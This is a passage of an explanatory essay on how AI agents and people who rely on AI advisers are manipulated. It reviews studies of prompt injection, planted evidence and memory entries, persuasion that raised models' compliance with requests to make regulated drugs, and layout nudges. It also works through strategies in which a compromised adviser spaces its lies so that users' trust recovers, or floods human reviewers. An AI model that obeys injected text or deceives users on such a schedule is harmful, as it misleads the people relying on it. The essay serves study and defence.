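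Some of the experiments may understate the problem. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom may be easier to exploit. Hackenburg and colleagues measured single conversations, while many people talk to the same assistant every day. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to discount it. Their reliance on an adviser may also change over time.

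How much this decay matters depends on how soon the person acts. A manipulated opinion about immigration policy affects a vote only if it lasts until election day, so fading protects the voter. But a loan officer can sign a loan, and a maintainer can accept code, before the effect fades. For such decisions, the immediate effect matters more than the effect measured in a follow-up survey.

The sceptic has a stronger case about stakes. People plausibly check more carefully when a mistake would mean losing a house or a job, and none of these experiments tested this. But high stakes help only if people also have the time and the means to check. The investors who sold Emulex had real money at risk, yet they sold within minutes.

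## How AI decision-makers are steered

Most experiments since 2025 suggest that AI agents are easier to steer than people, even though an agent can compare a hundred offers in seconds and never gets tired. Agents respond to many of the cues that work on people, sometimes far more strongly, and they have some weaknesses that people lack.

### One stream of text

Most AI agents run on a language model, a program that learns to predict how a text continues. When a company asks its agent to choose a supplier, the developer's rules, the company's request, the suppliers' web pages, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and any messages from other agents all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the rules and the request. But the marks are part of the sequence too, and the model has only learned to follow them, so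 nothing in its design stops it from treating a sentence on a supplier's page as an order. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes a blind spot at this boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

Training also makes models agreeable. After a model has learned from human writing, people rate its answers, and further training favours the ones they find helpful, polite and cooperative. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, suspect that this teaches models to give in to social pressure, but they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, similarly argue that the usual training discourages models from disputing the information they receive.

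*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which describes Microsoft's simulated market in which AI agents buy and sell, lists prompt injection, fake credentials and psychological persuasion as tactics to test. It also examines whether agents favour offers because of their search rank or the order in which they arrive. These correspond to four ways a dishonest supplier can influence an agent's decision, each of which changes something different.

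| Route | What the attacker alters | What changes in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model takes as an instruction | The task |
| False evidence | Retrieved pages, records or stored memory | What the agent takes to be true |
| Social pressure | The conversation around a request | How readily the agent agrees |
| Layout of choices | Order, defaults, badges or displayed prices | Which option wins, though the products are the same |

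### Prompt injection

After a prompt injection, an agent may have every price right and still recommend the wrong supplier, because it is now working on the attacker's task. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) describes earlier research in which crafted web pages got commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. The attacks succeeded more often when their wording overlapped with the user's request, presumably because the text then looked like part of the job. As more sellers used the attacks, recommendation rates fell for all products.

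Attackers can also place the instruction in pop-ups, banners and advertisements, as in earlier work listed by *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate web browsers. The study distinguishes these attacks from misleading interfaces, which may contain no explicit command. A fake login page, for example, works if the agent concludes that logging in is the next step of its task, so it could fool even an agent that had learned to refuse every order from a web page.

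Google DeepMind researchers call such dangers in an agent's surroundings "AI agent traps" and sort them into six types, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*.

How often an injection succeeds depends on the model, the exact text and any filters in place. An attacker can keep rewriting the text until a version works, so a good score against a fixed set of test attacks can overstate how secure a system is.

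### False evidence

Zhan and colleagues gave five agents claims to judge, with ten retrieved passages as evidence, and varied how many of the passages an attacker had written. With no attack, the agents reached a wrong verdict 7.9% of the time. One false passage raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. These figures exclude cases where the agent declined to answer. The first false passage caused most of the increase, so an attacker doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads.

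A neutral tone, like that of a news agency, misled the agents most often (54.8%), compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for a rumour. The agents rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident, but confident wording did not make false claims easier to spot. An attacker could apparently make agents more likely to reject a true report by making it sound unsure.

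These agents had no independent source to check against, and all five models date from 2024. An agent that can search further might do better.

An attacker can also waste an agent's effort without persuading it of anything. In another part of the study, agents followed references between academic papers, and the researchers added fake papers that led back to one another. GPT-4o entered these loops in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in 25.3%. Agents had ten steps per task, and those that entered a loop typically spent about half of their steps in it. This resembles flooding a human operator with false alarms to keep them busy during the real attack.

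False evidence lasts when an agent stores it in memory. Many agents keep notes about past tasks and their users' preferences, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a planted entry can lie dormant until after the safety checks have run. An experiment on shopping agents suggests how much such an entry could matter. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) added a sentence about the user to the agents' instructions. When it described the user as valuing expert recommendations, the agents chose the recommended product almost every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. When it described the user as distrusting experts, the recommendation had almost no effect. The researchers supplied these sentences openly, so the result only shows what a planted preference could do if the agent accepted it as genuine.

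### Social pressure

Meincke and colleagues tested whether classic techniques of human persuasion work on three models that reason in writing before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, the team asked them for help making regulated drugs, which the models are supposed to refuse. Each persuasive request had a counterpart without the technique. The models complied at least partly in 35.3% of the plain conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

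| Technique | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the model has already granted a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity: the request comes from someone close | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof: others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity: time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity: the asker has done a favour | 24% | 31% |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the total increase, and it may work differently on a model than on a person. People who have agreed once want to stay consistent. A language model continues a text, and after the milder request that text contains an example of the model complying, so it might simply be following the pattern. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques, since the effects depend heavily on how each prompt implemented them.

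The experiment measured rule-breaking, not supplier choice, but its basic lesson probably also applies to an agent with a spending limit or a list of approved firms, because someone would likewise be asking it to make an exception.

An AI system can also tailor text to persuade an AI decision-maker. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave a seller's agent the sales figures of eight competing products and had it rewrite the description of one of them, telling it not to invent features. The agent had one attempt at each rewrite. The rewritten products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was buying, so a seller who can easily test many rewrites needs to find only one that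 works this well.

### Three suppliers on a page

The layout of a page can change an agent's choice while leaving its task and the products alone. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and handed out badges at random too. Any effect of position or badges therefore had to come from the display. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$ and the agent picks it with probability

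$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

The score is the sum of separate terms for position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and the product's own appeal. It describes the agent's observed choices, and the agent might not calculate such a score itself.

Now take three suppliers, A, B and C, who offer the same goods with the same ratings, except that C charges 20% more. All three start in the lower row without badges. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted price weight is −1.623 per unit of the logarithm of price, so C's score is lower by $1.623 \times \ln 1.2 \approx 0.30$. With A and B at zero, C's share is

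$$\frac{e^{-0.30}}{1 + 1 + e^{-0.30}} \approx 0.27.$$

Moving C to the top row adds 1.224 to its score, which brings its total to about 0.93 and raises its share to 56%. If C instead stays in the lower row and gets an "Overall Pick" badge, the badge adds 1.060 and its share is 52%. The same calculation with the other fitted weights gives quite different results.

| C's share of choices | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
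|---|---|---|---|
| All three in the lower row, no badge | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| C moved to the top row | 56% | 51% | 32% |
| C given the badge | 52% | 45% | 69% |

When the page changes only the order of the options, only the position term changes. The agent still penalizes C just as much for its higher price, and A and B still split the remaining choices equally. Similarly, the badge changes only the badge term. If the agent explained its choice by praising C's quality, it could therefore sound sincere but be wrong about why it chose C.

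This three-supplier page is extrapolated from pages of eight consumer goods, and it leaves out differences between columns, which were also large. It is sensible for the agent to give some weight to a shop's endorsement, which may be evidence of quality. The agent has less reason to respond to a random position, which is no evidence of quality, although an agent that has learned from real shops might expect the better products at the top.

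The badge in the experiment came from the shop, and a supplier's own claim probably has less influence. Buecheler and colleagues measured the effect of such claims by showing an agent two matched products, adding one sentence to the description of one, and raising that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On these figures, C's 20% surcharge would cancel the advantage of almost any sentence C could write about itself.

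Allouah and colleagues estimate a much higher value for the shop's badge, equivalent to a price increase of 65% to 138%. But they extrapolated that figure from a fitted curve, and they had tested only price changes small enough not to transform the market. The direct measurement is therefore the better guide to what a claim is worth in money.

Pricing a cue also reveals a way that tests of agents can mislead. An agent that always takes the first option will seem indifferent between two products if the tester alternates their order, because it will choose each one half the time.

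### Defaults

A default is an option that applies unless the chooser changes it. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested defaults on decision models, a new kind of AI model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. In a simulated grocery store, three of these models had to buy one of two products in each of six categories, and one product in each pair was the target for steering. Without steering, the models picked the target 47% to 49% of the time. When the store preselected it, they kept it 97.5% to 99.9% of the time. A label claiming the highest customer satisfaction was less effective, and the models picked the target 75% to 96% of the time.

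Defaults may influence agents partly because agents carry out the task as a series of clicks. An agent can leave a preselected product in place and move to the next page without comparing it with the other option, and the result for the seller is the same as if the agent had compared them and chosen the default.

Kaltenpoth and colleagues compare this with an earlier version of the experiment on models that do write text. In that version, more reasoning reduced the share of agents that kept the default from 92% to 86%. But it raised the share that followed the satisfaction label, the sort of text a seller can write, from 96% to 98%.

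### How agents compare with people

Only some of these studies tested people on the same task. One of them, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), tested eight models on a game with baskets of hidden prizes, in which a player can pay to look inside before choosing. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. Suggestions made after the player had chosen had a less uniform effect. People switched 34% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only about 14% of the time. People accepted a default in 88% of games, while several models took it every time. The default was usually a good basket, and following it raised nearly everyone's earnings, so being more sensitive to nudges is not always harmful.

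The shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues is closer to real decisions. They compared 17 models with 30 people on the same 50 pairs of products. A short message, such as a best-seller claim or an expert's recommendation, changed people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37.2. The paper concludes that agents were more susceptible than people on every measure, but its table shows that messages affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people. The clearest difference was in ratings. A higher customer rating raised a product's chances by more than 30 points for 14 of the models and by only 5 for people, an effect too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 30.

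Many agents seem to decide by one dominant cue and use the next only when options tie on the first. OpenAI's o3 barely reacted to the messages when ratings and prices differed (7.7 points), but reacted much more when the researchers equalised both (48.4 points). When two products are equal, following a label does the user little harm. Nobody tested people with equalised ratings and prices, and they might well use the label as a tie-breaker too.

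Most of these effects run in the same direction as in human shoppers, who also prefer products that are endorsed, highly rated or at the top of the page. Scarcity is an exception, since a label saying that few items remained either had no effect on the agents in the mock shop or made them slightly less likely to choose the product.

Other effects have no real human counterpart. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever product it saw first by 88.8 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku disfavoured it by 35.4. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. No population of shoppers changes its habits overnight like this. A supplier who finds a model's quirk can also use it on every customer who buys through that model, whereas human quirks vary from one buyer to the next.

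### Do newer models resist better?

Allouah and colleagues gave AI shopping agents simple constraints, such as a budget or a brand, and the newest models they tested almost never broke them. Those models still made elementary mistakes when they weren't told what to look for. When products were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the older GPT-4o.

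The newer models also seem to resist persuasion better. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study by Meincke's group, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The increase in the newer models was less than half as large, but the earlier study used an easier request, to insult the user, so comparing the two increases doesn't give a clean measure of progress. The newer models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them, but flattery still made them more likely to comply.

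GPT-5 resisted messages on product pages much better than the older GPT-4o when the products' ratings and prices differed, but it was nearly as easy to sway when they were the same. With those differences, the messages shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30.7 points and GPT-5's by only 13.4. Without them, the shifts were 62.1 and 53.3 points. None of the text-writing models in these experiments is a current flagship, so the best agents may now be harder to sway than these results suggest.

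### Will training remove these weaknesses?

One argument for treating these weaknesses as engineering faults is that models differ so much. When one passage in ten was false, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 29% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 71%. When two products had the same rating, the order in which they appeared shifted GPT-5's choices by about 2 points and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 92. These models all read the same kind of page, so how their developers built or trained them must matter a great deal.

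Others think this exposure is inherent in an agent's work. An agent that ignored everything it read couldn't be manipulated this way, but it would be useless. Zhan and colleagues describe a "Grounding Paradox" in which an agent that defers to outside sources invents fewer facts but becomes more vulnerable to whoever controls those sources.

People often cite the persistence of these effects as support for this second view. Telling agents to ignore position hardly helped, and position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of data. In the basket game, neither step-by-step reasoning nor examples of human play eliminated the models' sensitivity. These results are good evidence that users can't fix the problem with instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether training could fix it, because nobody retrained the models.

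Zhan and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that resistance to one attack often brings vulnerability to another, which would mean that training only replaces one weakness with another. Among the four agents that used their tools properly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both false passages and looping references, and Qwen2.5-72B did worst against both.

Neither view is right about all four routes. It seems that training can remove an agent's preference for options in certain positions, since a developer can shuffle the options and penalise any such preference, and the agent loses almost nothing useful. Susceptibility to social pressure is harder to remove, because an assistant is more helpful if it is willing to reconsider when someone gives a reason. Prompt injection is harder still to prevent, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document,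 such as the steps for filling in a form. The model therefore has to judge whose instructions to follow, and an attacker will write instructions meant to mislead that judgement.

False evidence is the one weakness that training can't remove entirely. If a supplier's forged safety certificate looks exactly like a genuine one, training can't teach an AI agent to tell them apart. The agent has to check with the organization named as the issuer, as a human buyer would.

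## How people's reliance on an AI adviser is exploited

A false recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it. An attacker who controls the bank's AI adviser therefore needs the loan officer to keep trusting it, and every lie she notices makes her less likely to accept the next one. The damage depends on when the adviser lies and on how good her own judgement is once she stops trusting it. Other attackers gain more by making her distrust a good adviser.

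### A running score of reliance

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, model reliance as a running score. In its simplest form, the person updates the score after each task:

$$R_{\text{new}} = a R_{\text{old}} + (1-a) P.$$

Here $P$ is how well the adviser seemed to perform on the latest task, and $a$ is the weight she gives to the past. If her reliance is at or above a threshold, she accepts the adviser's answer without forming her own; otherwise, she decides for herself.

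Suppose the officer's reliance starts at 0.8, her threshold is 0.7, and $a$ is 0.5. The adviser recommends a bad loan and she approves it. She soon discovers the mistake and scores the adviser's performance at 0.3. Her reliance falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so she judges the next application herself. The adviser gets that one right, which she scores at 0.9. Her reliance rises to 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725, so she defers to the adviser again.

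An attacker who knows this can wait for her trust to recover before lying again. The table compares three lies spaced out this way with three in a row.

| Task | Spaced lies: reliance | What happens | Lies in a row: reliance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | She accepts a lie | 0.80 | She accepts a lie |
| 2 | 0.55 | Honest advice, she decides | 0.55 | Lie, she decides |
| 3 | 0.73 | She accepts a lie | 0.43 | Lie, she decides |
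| 4 | 0.51 | Honest advice, she decides | 0.36 | Honest advice, she decides |
| 5 | 0.71 | She accepts a lie | 0.63 | Honest advice, she decides |
| 6 | 0.50 | Honest advice, she decides | 0.77 | She accepts honest advice |

All three lies succeed when they are spaced out, but only the first succeeds when they come in a row. With these numbers, the attacker could lie on every second task indefinitely, because one correct answer always brings her reliance back to just above 0.7.

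Giving the past more weight isn't clearly safer for her. If $a$ is 0.8, a visible mistake lowers her reliance only to 0.70, so she would accept a second lie straight away. She would then need to see two correct answers before deferring again.

### When more lies do less damage

Fan and colleagues simulated ten consecutive tasks with $a$ at 0.8, the threshold at 0.7 and starting reliance at 0.8. They assumed that people are right 90% of the time on their own and the AI system 80%. They measured the average error in the final decisions for every number of attacks from zero to ten. The most damaging strategy used two attacks. With more attacks, the damage levelled off or fell, because people had stopped deferring to the AI system and the later attacks had no effect.

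The best plan for an attacker making two attacks was to attack on the first and last tasks and give honest answers in between to restore trust. The worst was to attack twice in a row. When Fan and colleagues varied their assumptions, a higher threshold, better human judgement and a more accurate AI system each reduced the damage, though human accuracy mattered more than AI accuracy.

The simulation had no human participants, and the figure of two attacks shouldn't be taken as a general rule. In the worked example, which uses the same threshold but a more forgiving officer, the attacker could succeed five times in ten. The paper's results are also sensitive to its settings. Its comparison of the two-attack plans sets honest performance at 0.7, which is also the threshold. If reliance depends only on performance, reliance that has fallen below 0.7 can approach the threshold but never reach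 it again, so the recovery the paper describes must depend on something else. The general finding that an attacker who lies too often loses influence is better supported than any particular number.

The simulation also assumes that an attack never affects the person's own judgement. This is reasonable when an altered road sign confuses only a car's software, but not when an AI adviser gives the person reasons to accept its advice.

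### Lies that nobody notices

In the model, $P$ is the adviser's performance as the person sees it. If the officer never discovers that the loan was bad, she may score the recommendation at 0.9, which raises her reliance from 0.8 to 0.85 and makes her easier to deceive again.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how well people notice wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. The 205 participants each saw 40 quiz questions with an AI system's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

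This comparison somewhat overstates how easily people are fooled, because it leaves out the cases in which they drew on their own knowledge. In those cases, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and statistics or citations. Flattery was generally less persuasive.

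The study partly supports the idea of a running score. Whether the previous answer was right made almost no difference to the next rating, as one would expect if participants had mostly failed to notice. The procedure did not include telling them which answers were right. But the next rating fell as participants gave more answers in a row a rating of 3 or below, from 4.1 after one such answer to about 2 after ten. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting attacks erodes trust. However, they counted any low rating of an attack as a detection, so the long runs may have come from people who distrusted the system from the start. Participants also rated their trust without making any decisions that depended on it.

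### Destroying trust in a good adviser

In the simulation, people were more accurate than the AI system, so making them distrust it improved later decisions. When the AI system is more accurate than people, an attacker can do more damage by making it look unreliable.

Fan and colleagues give formulas for the expected number of errors when an adviser lies once in a series of $n$ tasks. Let $e_H$ be the person's error rate and $e_M$ the adviser's when it is honest. If the lie comes in the last task, the expected number is $1 + (n-1)e_M$, because the person has followed honest advice until then. If it comes in the first task and the person never trusts the adviser again, the expected number is $1 + (n-1)e_H$. The table applies these formulas to ten tasks, for the accuracies in the simulation and for a case where the adviser is better.

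| Expected errors in ten decisions | Person 90% right, AI 80% | Person 80% right, AI 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| One lie, in the last task | 2.8 | 1.45 |
| One lie, in the first task | 1.9 | 2.8 |

In the first case an early lie leaves the person slightly better off than no lie at all. In the second it adds 2.3 errors, and most of them are her own. The lie itself accounts for 0.95, and the other 1.35 come from nine decisions that she makes without a better adviser's help. In general, the lost trust costs more than the accepted lie once she has ignored the adviser for more than

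$$\frac{1-e_M}{e_H-e_M}$$

decisions, which here means seven or more. This assumes that her trust does not return. If one correct answer restores it, as in the worked example, the loss is small. A high threshold also has a price in this case, because every time the person overrides an honest adviser she is more likely to be wrong.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, studied this kind of attack with 225 people recruited online, who identified birds in photographs with help from an AI system that was normally 96% accurate. Participants made a guess, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs with noise that was designed to be invisible to people and made the system name the wrong bird. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for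 others chose photographs they predicted people would find easy, based on an earlier test with 179 people.

The last ten photographs had no added noise, and the system identified every bird correctly, so rejecting its answer was always a mistake. Participants who had seen it fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). It made no clear difference whether the earlier wrong answers had been random birds or the birds that looked least like the one in the photograph.

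Timing explained only about 2% of the variation in reliance. The groups did not differ significantly in reported trust (p = 0.07) or in how often people switched to the system's answer after first disagreeing with it. Because every group experienced attacks, the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance in total.

The errors on easy photographs were useful to the attacker because people had a good chance of spotting them. The attacker wants an officer to catch a ridiculous recommendation so that she ignores the adviser on the next difficult file, though she may feel that she has defeated the attack.

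Lu and colleagues also designed a program to decide when such an attack is worthwhile. It estimates the person's trust from whether she accepts or rejects each recommendation, then weighs the likely gain from future rejections against the potential harm to the attacker, such as the risk of exposure. They tested it on simulated people modelled on the participants' behaviour. When the potential harm was small, the program did about as well as attacking every time, and when it was very large, about as well as never attacking. When the harm was moderate, the program did better than any of the simple strategies. Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders protect the easy cases most carefully, or use them as traps to detect attackers.

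### Three students and a lying adviser

A team might be safer than one person because its members can discuss the advice. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 teams of three university students, each of which played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players chose a difficulty level and answered the question separately before they saw the assistant's answer. They then discussed the answers in a chat and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. Finally, they learned the correct answer and their score.

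The points form an influence matrix, a table of how much weight each member of a group gives to every member's answer. Researchers also use such matrices to model groups that repeatedly average their opinions, but here the points served as bets for one round. If person $i$ gives member $j$ the share $A_{ij}$, and $p_j$ is 1 when member $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Score} = \mathbf{1}^{\top} A p = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{4} A_{ij}\,p_j.$$

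Each person's shares add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 3. Suppose only the first player is right, the assistant lies, and each person gives 0.4 to the assistant and 0.2 to each human, including themselves:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The team scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the assistant were removed and its points shared equally among the humans, each human would get a third from each person and the team would score 1.0, so the lie lowered the score by 0.4. If the team had learned to give the assistant only 0.1 and each human 0.3, the same lie would have lowered the score by just 0.1.

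For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In the last 15 it was adversarial, but the players weren't told. In each of these rounds it lied or told the truth, whichever it predicted would lower the team's score more over the coming rounds. When it lied, it agreed with the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong in that round. If all three players were right, it told the truth, because this improved its record without raising the team's score, which would be 3 however the team divided its points.

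To plan these lies, the assistant needed to predict how the team would divide its points. The researchers tried two ways of doing this. One was a simple trust model adapted from earlier research, in which a person's expected trust in a teammate with $n_s$ right answers and $n_f$ wrong ones is

$$\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}.$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ measure how strongly the person reacts to successes and failures, and they can differ between human and AI teammates. If both weights are 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give a trust value of 9/12, or 0.75, and another wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or about 0.69. The model then rescales the four values so that they add up to 1. The other method is a small neural network trained on data on human teams. Its inputs include the round number, who was right in the current round, and everyone's average accuracy over the last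 five rounds.

The learned model was a much better predictor than the simple model. The simple model predicted how people divided their points less accurately than just assuming an equal split every time.

Thirteen teams faced the attacker with the learned model, and they scored significantly lower than in their honest rounds (p < 0.01). The other 12 faced the attacker with the simple trust model, and their average score also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The attacker did significantly more damage with the learned model than with the simple one (p < 0.05).

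The teams noticed that something was wrong and, under the learned attacker, gave steadily fewer points to the options the assistant chose. But they didn't learn to give more to their best player or less to their worst. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the teams' distrust came too late to prevent much of the damage. People also gave the assistant more points on hard questions, where they were least able to check it. In a chat from an early, honest round, one player who had no idea of the answer leaned towards Hertfordshire only because the AI had chosen it.

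### How much of the loss came from lying?

The fall in scores reflects the loss of good advice as well as the harm from deception. In the honest rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time, while the players seem to have been right only about 42% of the time, judging by a table that covers 375 of the 625 rounds. Taking the assistant away would therefore have lowered the teams' scores too.

For a rough calculation, assume that each person gives the assistant 0.4 and divides the rest regardless of who is right. The expected score is then about 1.66 with the honest assistant (3 × (0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.75)), 1.26 without an assistant (3 × 0.42), and about 0.76 with one that always lies and keeps its 0.4. A team that recognized the lies immediately and gave the assistant nothing would still drop from 1.66 to 1.26 because, as in the bird experiment, spotting a bad adviser doesn't restore the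 help that a good one gave.

A control group with an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, and another that lost its assistant after ten, would have separated these effects. The comparison between the two attackers is better evidence that strategy matters, because both replaced the same honest assistant, but the two groups had only 12 and 13 teams.

Musaffar and colleagues also gave four language models the records of the games and asked them to divide the points. The models saw the players' chats, their answers and who had been right in earlier rounds. They did not see the questions, because they might have known the answers from training. The models also did worse in the adversarial rounds. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored slightly better than the human teams, and the other three models scored slightly worse.

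The instructions warned the models, but not the students, that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. This general warning was apparently not enough to protect the models. Performance fell most for the two reasoning models, and Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake may grow as the model reasons. But those models had also done best in the honest rounds, so their performance had further to fall. All four models are now old, and the attacker had planned its lies for human teams, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform against an attacker designed for it. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) use language models to detect such attackers.

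### Would this work outside a quiz?

Musaffar and colleagues think several limits make their attack largely ineffective in the real world. The attacker needs accurate and immediate information about who was right, which is available after every round of a trivia game. At work, the outcome may be slow to appear or open to dispute, and some decisions involve ethical questions with no agreed answer. The researchers' predictions also covered only short periods, and people may behave differently over months.

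That seems right about this attacker, but slow feedback also hurts the people under attack. The students became suspicious because they saw the assistant's mistakes within minutes. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower can't repay, and by then she may have approved hundreds of similar loans. Musaffar and colleagues expect that the harm could be greater where feedback is slow.

Without feedback, people often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about, according to earlier research that Lu and colleagues cite. An attacker could exploit this by having the adviser agree with the officer on every easy file and lie only on a difficult one. She would see an excellent record, but it would be no guide to the difficult files. None of these experiments tested that strategy over a long period, but the bird and quiz results both suggest it could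 work.

There is little other evidence. Fan and colleagues screened 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on deceiving AI systems with altered inputs and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use those systems. Their search relied partly on keywords and automatic comparisons of abstracts, so it may have missed some relevant papers.

Defenders can also use predictions of trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), an AI assistant gave reasons against its own answer when the user's trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20% among members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Pauses that forced people to think also reduced over-reliance. But this defence requires the assistant to be honest, because an attacker who controls it could use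 the same estimate of trust to decide when to lie.

### Flooding the reviewer

Many organisations use a different safeguard, in which the AI system handles routine cases and passes uncertain ones to a person. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could overload both the system and the person. The attack builds on "sponge attacks", which use inputs designed to make an AI system consume as much time and energy as possible. In earlier research described in the paper, one sponge attack raised the response time of Microsoft's translation service from a thousandth of a second to six seconds.

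Tag and colleagues extend the idea to the human reviewer. An attacker can alter many cases to lower the system's confidence in its answers, so that it sends the cases to a person. This works even if the system doesn't give a wrong answer. In one of their examples, an attacker targets an emergency loan programme after an environmental disaster by adding words associated with risk to applications. The system flags more of them for review, and people who urgently need money have to wait.

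Suppose a bank receives 500 applications a day and normally flags 30. An officer who spends eight hours on the flagged applications has 16 minutes for each. If an attacker gets 100 flagged instead, she must either spend less than five minutes on each or let a backlog build up. More computers would help the system keep up, but the bank can't add another trained officer the same day. Limiting the number of applications doesn't help either, because the total is still 500.

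The flood may also change how she relies on the adviser. In the full version of Fan and colleagues' model, time pressure increases reliance even when the adviser's performance stays the same. An officer with five minutes per file may therefore start accepting whatever the system suggests, even though these are the cases it is least certain about. Alternatively, as Tag and colleagues point out, so many unsure results could make her give up on a system that is still useful. Either reaction could help an attacker who wants to hide one fraudulent application among the flagged files or make the programme fail.

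Tag and colleagues propose monitoring the reviewer's workload as well as the computer's. They suggest sensors that detect stress or declining attention, which would mean the bank monitoring its own staff. A less intrusive suggestion is to mix in a few cases with known answers to check whether the reviewer still gets them right. The bank could also watch for a sudden rise in the share of uncertain cases, which it can measure without monitoring anyone. Tag and colleagues ran no experiments, so their work doesn't show how large a flood of cases it takes to make a reviewer's decisions worse.

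## How one manipulator sways a group of people and AI agents

People's opinions tend to converge during a discussion, so a manipulator can influence members it never addresses. Suppose a compromised AI agent on the bank's credit committee persuades one loan officer that an applicant is safe. She will probably repeat the case to her colleagues in her own words, and they have no reason to distrust her. Discussion can also expose the lie, if somebody knows the claim is false and the others listen.

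### A member who never moves

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of group opinion in 1974. Each member's opinion is a number, here from 0 (refuse the loan) to 1 (grant it). In every round, each member $i$ replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The weights form an influence matrix, as in the trivia experiment, but here the group applies it again and again.

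Suppose the honest members all start at 0, while a manipulator holds 1 and never changes. Each honest member gives the manipulator a weight of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 among the honest members. They all share the same opinion $x(t)$, so

$$x(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.9\,x(t), \qquad x(t) = 1 - 0.9^{t}.$$

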